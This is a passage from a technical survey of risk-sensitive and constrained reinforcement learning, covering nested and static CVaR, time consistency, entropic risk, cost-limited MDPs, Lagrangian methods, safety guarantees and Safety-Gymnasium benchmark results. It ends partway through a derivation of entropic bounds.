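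Nested CVaR with α below 0.5 has the same problem on this tree. Shapiro and Pichler's results give two remedies. The agent can mix some of the mean into the one-step measure, so that every outcome affects its value, or it can work backward and choose the best action in each state.

### The nested form and its Bellman equation

Time consistency largely determines the form of the objective. Suppose that a known reward adds its own amount to the value, and that a stream of zero rewards is worth 0. Let V be the value at step 2 of all rewards from step 2 onward. V is random when seen from step 1.

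Now compare the original rewards with a stream that has the same first reward, pays V at step 2 and pays nothing afterward. At step 2 both are worth V in every situation, so time consistency, applied in both directions, makes them equally good at step 1. Later rewards therefore affect the value at step 1 only through V. Repeating the argument gives the nested form, which Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, compare to the tower property of expectations:

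R₁ + ρ₁(R₂ + ρ₂(R₃ + … + ρ_{H−1}(R_H) … )).

Each ρ_h is a one-step risk measure that the agent applies with the information available at step h.

Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). His Markov risk measures make the value of future rewards a function of the current state. The Bellman equation is then

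V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + ρ(V_{h+1}(S′)) },

where S′ is the random next state. By monotonicity, a better continuation in one next state never lowers the value on the right, so the agent can optimize each state separately. The resulting policy needs only the current state and the step, whereas the threshold method for static CVaR also has to track past rewards.

With discounting, γρ replaces ρ. Porteus's recursion is the case where ρ is the entropic risk measure. It has a unique solution, as does the recursion for every ρ that is monotone and translation invariant.

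For a coherent ρ, each step has its own worst-case reweighting of the transition probabilities. CVaR applied at every step can make any transition up to 1/α times as likely, so over H steps it can make a path up to 1/α^H times as likely. Static CVaR, which is applied once to the return of the whole episode, can make a path at most 1/α times as likely.

### Ten small losses

Suppose an episode has ten independent steps, and each loses 1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes at each step are the losses, so the one-step CVaR is −1. Applying CVaR at each step, from the last to the first, gives a value of −1 for the last step, −2 for the last two, and −10 for the whole episode. An episode returns −10 only if all ten steps lose, which has probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

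For the static CVaR, we need the distribution of the total.

| Number of losses | Probability | Part in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.349 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 4 or more | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The average return over the worst tenth is about −2.85. Static CVaR would reach −10 only at a level of one in ten billion or lower.

Now suppose the same total arrives in a single step, with the probabilities in the table. The nested CVaR is now −2.85, although the return distribution is the same. A nested value can therefore depend on when the agent learns about the outcome as well as on the return distribution, so it cannot generally be read as the average of the worst tenth of returns, or of any other fixed fraction.

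The nested objective can also be less pessimistic than the static one. In the running example at α = 0.7, the risky action is worth 14.3 in state 1, and state 2 is worth 10. Applying CVaR to the coin toss between them gives 11.2, while the static CVaR of the risky policy is −7.1. The values differ because the worst 70% of all episodes include losses from state 1 but none of its wins, whereas the one-step CVaR in state 1 counts some of the wins. An agent with the nested objective therefore takes the risky action, while one with the static objective takes the safe action.

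The number of steps is often an engineering choice. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) considers a trader who offsets the risk of a financial contract by buying and selling other assets. The total error is the sum of N independent errors with mean 0, scaled so that the total's standard deviation σ does not depend on N. The magnitude of nested CVaR then grows in proportion to √N, while static CVaR approaches a fixed limit. For normally distributed errors with σ = 1 and α = 0.1, the static value is −1.75 however often the trader acts. Over a year, the nested value is about −6 with monthly trading and −28 with daily trading, although the total error has the same distribution.

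### Which measures are time consistent

Entropic risk avoids this conflict. In the ten-step example at β = 1, each step is worth −log(0.9 + 0.1e), or about −0.159, and the whole episode is worth −1.59 whether the agent applies the measure once or ten times. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that no other family of law-invariant measures has this property, under these conditions:

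- Every step reveals fresh, continuous randomness, and returns are bounded.
- The measures are monotone and translation invariant, and give a return of 0 the value 0.
- The value at the start depends only on the return distribution.
- Any chance of losing a fixed amount makes a position worse than nothing.
- The family is time consistent.

The measures must then be entropic, with the same β at every stage. The mean (β = 0) and the worst case (β = ∞) are limiting cases, and β can be negative for risk-seeking agents.

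The proof approximates returns with random walks made of small coin tosses. Each toss wins or loses a small amount ε, plus a fixed payment chosen so that the unknown measure values the toss at exactly 0. With the right β, entropic risk also values it at 0. Both measures then value a random walk of these tosses at its starting point, and by time consistency this still holds if a rule stops the walk early. With small enough tosses and a suitable stopping rule, the distribution of the stopped walk can be made as close as desired to any bounded return distribution. Since both measures depend only on the distribution, they agree on every bounded return.

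Coherent measures are positively homogeneous, and entropic risk has this property only in its two limits, the mean and the worst case, so these are the only coherent measures that qualify. The theorem assumes continuous randomness, which finite trees lack. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* covers finite trees and shows that nesting law-invariant coherent measures gives a law-invariant result only for the mean and the worst case.

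Any other measure fails one of the conditions. Static CVaR is not time consistent, and nested CVaR does not depend on the return distribution alone. Kupper and Schachermayer show that if translation invariance is dropped, the certainty equivalent of any continuous, strictly increasing utility function qualifies, given strict monotonicity and some continuity. For example, an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its final wealth never abandons its plan. But its decisions depend on its current wealth, so it must keep track of past rewards.

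This theorem, like Marthe and colleagues' result on dynamic programming, concerns undiscounted returns. With discounting, even an agent with an entropic objective can abandon its plan if it solves the problem again with the same β, as in the lottery example.

### The case for each side

Static objectives are easier to interpret than nested ones, which Moghimi and Ku give as a reason to prefer them. But they acknowledge that it is unclear what preference a policy trained on a static objective follows at later stages. Rojas and Lee (2025) agree in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that nested measures are typically hard to interpret, and attribute their appeal to time consistency and Bellman-like recursions. Cherrat and colleagues choose the static objective because the nested one depends on the trading frequency.

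Shapiro and Pichler interpret the nested value as the total cost of buying insurance at each stage for the following period. In the ten-step example, an insurer that prices each period by its CVaR charges 1 per step, so the agent pays 10 in total to cover an expected loss of 1. The 10 is a price under this pricing rule and does not imply that a loss of 10 is likely.

Consistency matters most when the agent, or whoever takes over from it, will reconsider the policy partway through. An agent with a static objective has to remember its original threshold and keep following it even after a bad start. That may be reasonable for a robot on a ten-minute task, but it is harder to expect of a fund whose managers and clients change.

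Time consistency lets an agent change its mind after some observations. It rules out only cases like the running example, where one policy is at least as good after every possible observation but worse beforehand. Rojas and Lee describe a stricter condition. They object that time consistency prevents new observations from changing how risky one option looks relative to another, and that an agent that never stops learning must allow such changes.

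*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compares a static CVaR objective with a nested one. Agents were trained in a simulated market to hedge an option on a basket of assets, trading daily for a year. The static objective was better at reducing risk at the end of the contract. With less time left, the nested objective gave consistently lower risk, which fell steadily as the remaining time shortened, while the static policy's risk rose. A trader who starts a one-year hedge and will certainly finish it therefore has reason to prefer the static policy, but one who may take over a position midway has reason to prefer the nested policy.

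Nested objectives are also easier to compute, since they need no record of past rewards. Ruszczyński and Zhang point out that one-step CVaR even allows unbiased learning from single transitions. The agent treats the threshold η as part of its action, and the quantity

r(s, a) + η − (1/α)(η − V(S′))₊

has the right expectation for each choice of a and η.

Their own algorithm uses a one-step measure, the expected value of the lowest of N sampled next values. Over K episodes of H steps each, the algorithm's total shortfall relative to the optimal policy grows at most in proportion to N^{H−1}√K, ignoring other factors. With N = 2, going from 10 to 20 steps multiplies N^{H−1} by 1,024. The guarantee for learning the Bellman equation's solution from data therefore weakens quickly as episodes get longer, even though the equation is simple.

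Some distributional methods learn the return distribution from each state and choose the action whose distribution has the best CVaR at a fixed level. Moghimi and Ku note that the resulting policies are optimal for neither static nor nested risk. Such an agent values the ten-step episode at −2.85, so it would choose the episode over a sure loss of 5, but an agent with the nested objective would not. In the coin-toss example, it takes the safe option after a 0, whereas an agent that follows the best static plan does not.

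### Fitting the later measures to the policy

Whether a policy is time consistent depends on the later objectives, so another option is to choose those objectives to suit the policy. The coin-toss plan becomes consistent if the agent maximizes the mean after a 0 and the worst case after a 100. Shapiro and Li start from a given policy and construct one-step measures that make it time consistent.

The construction requires that, for each alternative action in a state, the given policy's immediate reward has a positive chance of being at least as high as the alternative's. The new measure subtracts the given policy's reward from the alternative's, keeps only the cases where the alternative does no better, and takes the lowest resulting value. The given policy differs from itself by 0, so its value is 0 in every state. Any other policy has a value of at most 0, so the given policy is optimal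 at every stage.

The condition excludes some sensible policies. A policy that accepts a sure loss of reward now to prevent a disaster later does not qualify, because skipping the precaution gives a higher immediate reward in every case. The condition also admits many poor policies, because a policy only has to match each alternative some of the time.

Shapiro and Li note that the constructed measures depend on the given policy and are not law-invariant. The construction therefore does not make static CVaR time consistent, and it cannot help the agent choose a policy, since the measures can only be built once a policy is given. The resulting values also carry no information about the return. In the running example, suppose chance decides whether the gamble would win or lose even if the agent plays safe. The construction then works for either policy. The measures that justify the safe policy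 count only losing gambles, and those that justify the risky policy count only winning ones. Each policy gets a value of 0 under its own measures, although the risky policy loses 50 in a fifth of episodes and the safe policy never loses.

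## Safety constraints and how they differ from risk objectives

A risk objective combines good and bad outcomes into one number. Engineers often prefer to keep them separate, for example by training a delivery robot to finish as many trips as possible while limiting its collisions. The agent still maximizes its average return, but it must keep a second quantity, called the cost, below a limit. Researchers usually call this approach safe reinforcement learning.

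### The constrained problem

At every step, the agent now receives a cost as well as a reward. Write C for the total cost of an episode, possibly discounted like the return. A constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, is the problem

maximize E[Z] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where d is the limit. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

In the running example, suppose that each loss of 50 has a cost of 1 and that the limit d is 0.1. The expected cost is then the probability of a loss. The risky policy breaks the limit because it loses with probability 0.2. The safe policy never loses, but its mean return is only 5. A better policy takes the risky action in state 1 half the time. It loses with probability 0.1 and has a mean return of 15.

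Linear programming finds such policies when the transition probabilities are known. The unknowns are the frequencies x(s, a), the expected number of times per episode that the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the problem becomes

maximize Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d

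and Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′,

with no frequency below 0. Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the last equation makes the number of actions in a state equal the number of arrivals there. To recover the policy, divide x(s, a) by the total frequency of state s. In the example, state 1 has a total frequency of 0.5. If x is the frequency of the risky action, the expected return is 5 + 40x and the expected cost is 0.4x. The limit allows x = 0.25, which is half of the visits to state 1.

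Without a constraint, some optimal policy always takes one fixed action in each state. A cost limit may force the agent to randomize, but some optimal policy does so in at most one state, between two actions. This follows from writing the problem as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. A linear program has an optimal solution with no more nonzero unknowns than constraints, and the constraints here are one balance equation for each state plus the cost limit. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one action, so at most one state can have two.

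### The Lagrangian method

A linear program needs a table of states, so it is no use for a robot with a neural network policy. Most algorithms for such problems replace the limit with a price λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E[Z] − λ(E[C] − d).

If reward and cost have the same discount factor, this is an ordinary expected return with the reward r − λc, plus the constant λd. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

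1. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d)), where η is a small step size. This raises the price if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below.

In the running example, the risky action in state 1 is worth 40 − 0.4λ and the safe action is worth 0, so the correct value of λ is 100. When λ is below 100, the agent always takes the risky action and λ rises, and when λ is above 100, the agent always takes the safe action and λ falls. λ settles near 100, but the policy keeps switching. On average over training, the agent takes the risky action half the time, which is the correct rate, but the policy it has when training stops is either too dangerous or too cautious.

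Neural networks change more gradually, but they oscillate too. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest two reasons. Once the policy satisfies the limit, λ falls, the reward dominates again and the policy drifts back across the boundary. The agent has also learned its reward estimates mostly outside the safe region, so they can be unreliable inside it. Their method searches for a nearby action with a lower predicted cost and pulls the policy toward it, using a second multiplier that does not fall when the policy becomes safe.

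A designer could also choose a fixed λ. In *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, Kim and Oh (2022) point out that engineers do this when they add hand-tuned penalties to the reward. A fixed penalty can work well. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to squat, and ordinary reinforcement learning with a suitable penalty was about as safe and successful as their constrained method. But the right penalty varied a lot between tasks, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance.

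### What a limit on the average permits

Suppose the limit on average cost per episode is 25, a common choice in benchmarks. A policy whose cost is 0 or 50 with equal probability is feasible, although half of its episodes exceed 25. A policy whose cost is 1,000 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest is also feasible, because its average cost is 10. A policy can even be feasible if its cost is 26 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest, because the average is 24.96.

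If an episode's cost C is never negative and its average is at most d, Markov's inequality gives P(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k. With d = 25, at most half of all episodes can have a cost of 50 or more, and at most a tenth can have a cost of 250 or more. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) notes that the same limit only keeps the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes at or below d/α, which is 250 for the worst tenth.

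In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left as often as it likes before it goes right and stops. Each move left earns 1 unit of reward and causes 1 unit of damage. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. A third of its episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 reaches 20. An agent that goes left exactly five times has the same average return and never exceeds 5 units of damage, but the standard constraint does not favor it because it limits only expected damage, which is the same for both.

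### Stricter limits

Three common alternatives restrict more than the average:

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Limit on the probability of violation (chance constraint) | P(C > d) ≤ δ |
| CVaR constraint | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d |
| Limit in every episode (almost-sure constraint) | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |

High costs are bad, so CVaR here is the average over the highest fraction α of costs. The next table applies all four limits to some simple policies, with d = 25 and α = δ = 0.1. Bold figures break their limit.

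| Cost per episode | Mean | P(C > 25) | CVaR | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 50, equally likely | 25 | **0.5** | **50** | **50** |
| 10,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | **100** | 0.01 | **1,000** | **10,000** |
| 1,000 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0.01 | **100** | **1,000** |
| 200 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 20 | **200** |
| Always 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

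A chance constraint limits how often violations happen but not how bad they are, so it can allow policies that the limit on the average excludes. A CVaR constraint with α = δ is stricter than both because it requires the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to be at most d. The mean cost over all episodes can't be higher than that average, so it must also be at most d. At most a tenth of episodes can cost more than d, since otherwise the average over the worst tenth would exceed d. Of these constraints, only the limit on every episode excludes the policy that rarely costs 200.

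**Chance constraints.** In robotics, the violation is usually an event, such as entering an unsafe area at any point in the episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that most methods do not handle the probability of such an event directly but rely on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability, so the limit is safe, but it can be much too strict. A robot that enters the unsafe area in 1% of episodes and stays there for 20 steps each time spends 0.2 steps there on average. It fails a limit of 0.1 on expected unsafe steps, although it easily meets a limit of 0.1 on the probability. If only the first unsafe step in each episode is counted, the expected count equals the probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning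 Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves a discounted version of this for problems in which the agent can never leave the unsafe region.

Mestres and colleagues handle such constraints without a multiplier. Let V be the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, which is negative for a safe policy. Each update takes the step ξ closest to the one that would improve the reward fastest, subject to

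aV + ∇V·ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

for positive constants a and b. A safe policy can thus use up only part of its safety margin in one update, and an unsafe one has to reduce its violation. In their experiments, penalizing only the event itself tended to stall learning, so they used a smooth cost for each step instead. They also discounted later costs, which weakens the link to the probability. Over the 500 control steps of one of their humanoid episodes, a discount factor of 0.99 would raise the guaranteed limit from δ to about 30δ unless the designer tightened the constraint to compensate.

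**CVaR constraints.** Keswani and colleagues train a network to estimate the quantiles of future cost. They average the highest quantiles and multiply the result by λ to get the penalty. They adjust λ using the actual costs of recent episodes rather than the network's estimates, because a network that underestimates the tail early in training would keep the penalty too low. Their policy takes into account only the cost still to come from each state, so it does not exactly control the CVaR of the whole episode. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the remaining cost budget to the state, much as the threshold method for CVaR objectives does with rewards.

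Kim and Oh instead assume that total costs follow a normal distribution, which makes CVaR the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes, this gives a CVaR of 185 at α = 0.1, where the true value is 100, and 275 at α = 0.01, where the true value is 1,000. The assumption is therefore most dangerous for the rare disasters that CVaR constraints are meant to prevent.

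**Limits in every episode.** To keep the total cost within d in every episode, the agent has to track its remaining budget b, which starts at d and becomes (b − c)/γ after a step with cost c. Wachi and colleagues show that the total stays within the limit exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues' Sauté RL therefore adds the budget to the state. In the left–right example, an agent with the budget in its state goes left until the budget is gone. But if every action has even a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that costs more than d, no policy satisfies the constraint.

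### Whether a constraint changes the objective

Researchers often distinguish safe from risk-aware reinforcement learning by what each optimizes. Gan and colleagues, for example, write that safe reinforcement learning does not change the optimality criterion, while risk-aware learning does. The terminology is not settled, since a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, cited by Wachi and colleagues, lists the constrained criterion as one of several optimization criteria. The mathematical difference is clearer and depends on the constraint.

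When the constraint limits expected cost, the Lagrangian is an expected return with the reward r − λc. In the running example with λ = 100, this has the same effect as changing the reward for a loss from −50 to −150. The agent remains risk-neutral, so it ranks two policies equally if they have the same average reward and the same average cost, however widely their outcomes vary.

With a chance constraint, the agent also maximizes an average, even though the constraint concerns the tail. Subtracting λ times the probability of a violation from the objective is the same, in expectation, as subtracting λ from the return once if a violation happens. The state may need to record past costs.

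The distinction blurs for CVaR constraints. Suppose the cost is simply the negative of the return, so that the constraint is CVaR_α(Z) ≥ b for some floor b. The Lagrangian is then

E[Z] + λ CVaR_α(Z) − λb.

Apart from constants, this is the weighted average of the mean and CVaR that Moghimi and Ku use as a risk objective. For a given λ, the constrained agent and the agent with the risk objective maximize the same thing. If the cost is a separate quantity, such as collisions, the constrained agent is risk-averse about collisions but risk-neutral about its reward.

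Even then, a constraint lets the designer choose the limit on risk, and training finds the weight on risk needed to meet it. If the designer chooses the weight instead, as in a risk objective, they have to accept the resulting risk. A constraint also provides no incentive to be safer than required, whereas a risk objective keeps trading return for safety.

A constraint and a risk objective can also select different policies. At α = 0.5, the risky policy has a mean of 25 and a CVaR of −14, and the safe policy has a mean of 5 and a CVaR of 0. Suppose there is also a third policy with a mean of 10 and a CVaR of −5, and the constraint is a CVaR of at least −5. If the agent cannot randomize, the third policy has the highest mean of those that meet the constraint. But with a weight of λ on CVaR, the third policy has a higher Lagrangian than the safe policy only if λ is below 1, and a higher one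 than the risky policy only if λ is above 1.67, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

For a limit on expected cost, randomizing between policies closes such gaps, because the expected cost of a mixture is the average of the policies' expected costs. The CVaR of a mixture, however, can be worse than the average of the policies' CVaRs. For example, if one policy always returns 0 and another always returns 10, choosing between them with equal probability gives a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5, although the average of their CVaRs is 5. With a CVaR constraint, the Lagrangian method can therefore miss the best policy even when randomizing is possible.

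### Three guarantees

A paper may describe its method as safe in any of three senses.

| Guarantee | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The trained policy meets the limit on average | E[C] ≤ d for the final policy |
| Every policy used in training does so, with high probability | P(E[C] ≤ d for every policy used) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Every episode meets the limit | P(C ≤ d in every episode) = 1 |

Suppose the limit on average cost per episode is 25, and an agent trains for 1,000 episodes, always using policies whose episodes have a cost of 0 or 50 with equal probability. Every policy meets the limit, but about 500 episodes have a cost above 25. The δ in the table is the chance that some policy during training has an average cost above the limit, so δ = 0.01 does not mean that 99% of episodes stay within it.

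Many popular algorithms lack even a safety guarantee for the final policy. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for Constrained Policy Optimization or for the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard training algorithm. Other algorithms have a guarantee that applies only after convergence. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset causes no harm during training, because it does not act, but its final policy may still be unsafe.

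Safety throughout training requires prior knowledge, since an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot rule out that its first action will be disastrous. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes a rough model of the environment with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe in every environment within that bound. The algorithm samples many plausible environments and uses only policies that meet a tightened limit in all of them. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the real environment. As data accumulate, the samples become more alike and the agent can try more ambitious policies. The limit that the algorithm guarantees is still on expected cost.

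Mestres and colleagues prove that if training starts from a safe policy, later policies will, with high probability, exceed the limit by at most a small amount that depends on errors in the estimated costs and gradients. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, the theorem requires about 440 million episodes before each update if the error tolerance is 0.1, gradient estimates lie between −1 and 1, and the failure probability is 0.0001 per update. They acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theorem's data requirement, and that their policies were safer in practice than it guarantees.

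Guarantees for every episode also differ in when they start. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the limit to hold with certainty even during training. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the policy their method converges to stays safe at all times, whatever disturbances occur. Their method caps the estimated value of the task at an estimate of how safe the policy will remain. The proof is for problems with finitely many states, and they note that the strict guarantee is lost with neural networks.

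### Limits and achieved costs in recent experiments

Most recent experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, in which simulated robots incur costs for touching hazards or moving too fast. Liu and colleagues trained each method five times with a cost limit of 25 and ran 500 test episodes. The table gives the mean cost and standard deviation on four of their eight tasks. SAC and TD3 are standard learning algorithms, "Lagrangian" marks the method described above, and CVPO is another constrained method.

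| Method | Half-cheetah speed | Hopper speed | Point robot to goal | Car to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, Lagrangian | 195.3 ± 389.3 | 17.1 ± 34.1 | 21.3 ± 24.4 | 25.9 ± 25.5 |
| TD3, Lagrangian | 9.9 ± 5.4 | 72.9 ± 111.1 | 24.1 ± 22.0 | 27.3 ± 25.3 |
| CVPO | 19.2 ± 12.7 | 10.8 ± 10.2 | 24.9 ± 25.3 | 23.5 ± 25.6 |
| SAC, SGPC | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 6.9 | 12.6 ± 16.7 | 13.0 ± 18.5 |
| TD3, SGPC | 15.6 ± 11.2 | 0.7 ± 1.3 | 9.6 ± 12.6 | 14.4 ± 18.2 |

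On the navigation tasks, the older methods have average costs close to the limit of 25 and standard deviations about as large as those averages. CVPO meets the limit on the point-robot task with an average of 24.9, but if its costs followed an exponential distribution, which has equal mean and standard deviation, 37% of its episodes would exceed the limit. The new method has lower averages, but its standard deviation is larger than its mean in all four navigation results. On the hopper task, where the limit is 5, the Lagrangian version of TD3 has an average cost of 390 and SAC with SGPC has 0.

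Keswani and colleagues used the same limit on ten tasks. Their CVaR method had an average cost below 25 on all ten and the lowest cost on seven. The Lagrangian version of SAC exceeded the limit on four tasks, and an earlier CVaR method, WCSAC, exceeded it on one, with an average cost of 29.1. On the half-cheetah task, Lagrangian SAC had an average cost of only 7, compared with 195 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Results for the same algorithm can evidently depend heavily on the implementation and the training runs.

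In a driving simulator, Keswani and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 collisions or similar incidents per episode, and none of the methods met it. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

Rao and colleagues set the limit to 0 and added an adversary that tried to make the robots fail. Over 1,500 test episodes on each of 11 tasks, their method's highest average cost was 0.03. If each violation adds at least 1 to the cost, at most 3% of the episodes on that task contained one. The Lagrangian methods' average costs ranged from 0 on some tasks to 153 on the worst. Even a test without failures would not prove that a policy never fails. Each trained policy was tested for 300 episodes, and a policy that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 5% chance of completing that many without a failure.

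A policy can have a lower average cost than another and still have serious accidents more often. In He and colleagues' navigation tests, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to an obstacle.

| Method | Average cost | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| RCPO (limit on expected cost) | 1.17 | 4.0% |
| VIA (CVaR limit, by He and colleagues) | 1.52 | 1.7% |
| WCSAC (CVaR limit) | 1.79 | 12.0% |
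| CVaR-CPO (CVaR limit) | 3.22 | 24.0% |

RCPO had the lowest average cost but collided more often than VIA. The difference in collision rates is small compared with each method's standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, so it may be due to chance. The other two CVaR methods had many more collisions than RCPO, so a constraint that is stricter in theory does not ensure a safer robot.

### What a cost limit leaves open

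All of these limits apply to cost, so the reward can still vary freely. A delivery robot that never collides may complete ten trips every day, or twenty on some days and none on others. If the cost is defined from the reward itself, the limit does restrict the return, but only on the side of bad outcomes.

Liu and colleagues' results on the hopper task show that satisfying a cost constraint can have little to do with how much returns vary. Both versions of their method are well within the cost limit of 25. The TD3 version has a lower average cost than the SAC version, 0.7 compared with 4.0, but its return is 827 with a standard deviation of 521, while the SAC version's return is 1,121 with a standard deviation of 85.

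## What an exactly known risk value says about the next return

Suppose that an engineer knows a policy's return distribution exactly and computes its CVaR or entropic risk without error. The engineer can read a prediction interval straight from the distribution, for example from its 5% quantile to its 95% quantile, and has no need of the risk value. A hospital or robot operator who receives only the risk value is in a different position. Leaving estimation error aside, the case for the view of Gan and colleagues that risk-averse methods generally do not supply prediction intervals has three premises:

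1. Distributions with the same risk value can have very different prediction intervals.
2. A risk value does give a lower bound on the return, which holds with at least a known probability.
3. The actual probability depends on the shape of the distribution, so the bound is not calibrated.

### One number does not fix an interval

Suppose policy A's returns are uniform between 0 and 100, and policy B's are uniform between 2 and 22. The worst 5% of returns lie between 0 and 5 for A and between 2 and 3 for B. Both average 2.5, so the two policies have the same CVaR at α = 0.05. But the central 90% interval runs from 5 to 95 for A and from 3 to 21 for B. CVaR does not depend on how high the returns above the 5% quantile are.

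Entropic risk depends on the whole distribution, but it still compresses it into one number. For normally distributed returns it equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance, so a higher mean can offset a wider spread:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | Central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 only |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | −6.4 to 26.4 |
| 25 | 20 | 5 | −7.9 to 57.9 |

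A few risk values can be enough to give prediction intervals if the shape of the distribution is known. For example, CVaR at two levels determines the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and therefore all its intervals. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (Assa, Lin and Wang, 2022) does something similar without assuming normality. PELVE, introduced by Li and Wang, is the factor c for which CVaR at level cα equals VaR at level α. From PELVE and VaR at the 1% and 5% levels, the paper reconstructs the quantiles of daily losses on Apple shares, and the results are close to the quantiles in the data.

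That reconstruction uses four numbers and an assumed shape for the extreme tail. Assa and colleagues point out that the solution is not unique. For instance, a factor of 2.5 at the 1% level fits both a normal distribution, whose losses are unbounded, and a generalized Pareto distribution with a maximum loss. Their method also does not constrain the quantiles outside the loss tail, so it does not determine the upper end of a prediction interval. When a risk value does lead to an interval this way, most of the information comes from the assumed shape.

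### The lower bound

Since CVaR is never higher than VaR,

P(Z < CVaR_α(Z)) ≤ P(Z < VaR_α(Z)) ≤ α.

At α = 0.05, at least 95% of episodes have a return at or above the CVaR, whatever the shape of the distribution. If a policy satisfies CVaR_α(Z) ≥ b, its return falls below b with probability at most α. These bounds apply to the CVaR of the whole return. With a nested CVaR, more than a fraction α of returns can fall below the computed value.

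For entropic risk, the bound that underlies EVaR, which comes from Markov's inequality, holds for any β and any probability δ:

P(Z ≤ ρ_β(Z) − (1/β) log(1/δ)) ≤ δ.

Minimizing the probability that the return misses a target is hard, so *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses this kind of bound to replace that problem with easier ones that involve entropic risk.

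Without the correction (1/β) log(1/δ), the bound can fail. Consider a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Its entropic risk at β = 0.01 is about 0.63, but 99% of outcomes are lower. The correction can also make the bound too loose to be useful. For the risky policy in the running example, the entropic risk at β = 0.01 is 11.4, and with δ = 0.05 the bound is about −288, although the policy never returns less than −50. EVaR uses the β that gives the tightest bound at the chosen level, and at 5% it gives −50.

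Engineers use risk values this way. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) derives a safety guarantee from the ordering of EVaR, CVaR and VaR. In terms of rewards, the guarantee is that if the EVaR of a robot's safety margin is at least 0, then its VaR is also at least 0, and the margin is negative with probability at most α.

A known risk value therefore does give some information about the next return. The range from CVaR upward is a one-sided prediction interval with at least 95% coverage, which Tian and colleagues would call conservative. An upper limit would require a similar bound on the best returns, such as the average of the top 5%, which an agent that maximizes CVaR does not compute.

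### How often returns fall below the bound

The return falls below a calibrated 95% lower bound 5% of the time. The next table shows how often it falls below CVaR and EVaR at α = 5%.

| Return distribution | Below CVaR | Below EVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Normal | 1.96% | 0.7% |
| Exponential loss tail | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Pareto loss tail, index 2 | 1.25% | 0 (EVaR is −∞) |

The CVaR figures follow from the factor c in Assa and colleagues, because the miss rate is α/c. For a uniform return, c is 2, since the average of the worst 5% lies halfway into the tail. For an exponential loss tail, c is e, or about 2.72. With a Pareto tail of index 2, the probability of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/x². The average loss beyond any threshold is then twice the threshold, and a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely to be exceeded, so c is 4. Heavier tails have a larger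 c, so the miss rate is below 1% at an index of 1.5 and goes to 0 as the index approaches 1.

For a normal return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the entropic bound is

μ − βσ²/2 − (1/β) log(1/α).

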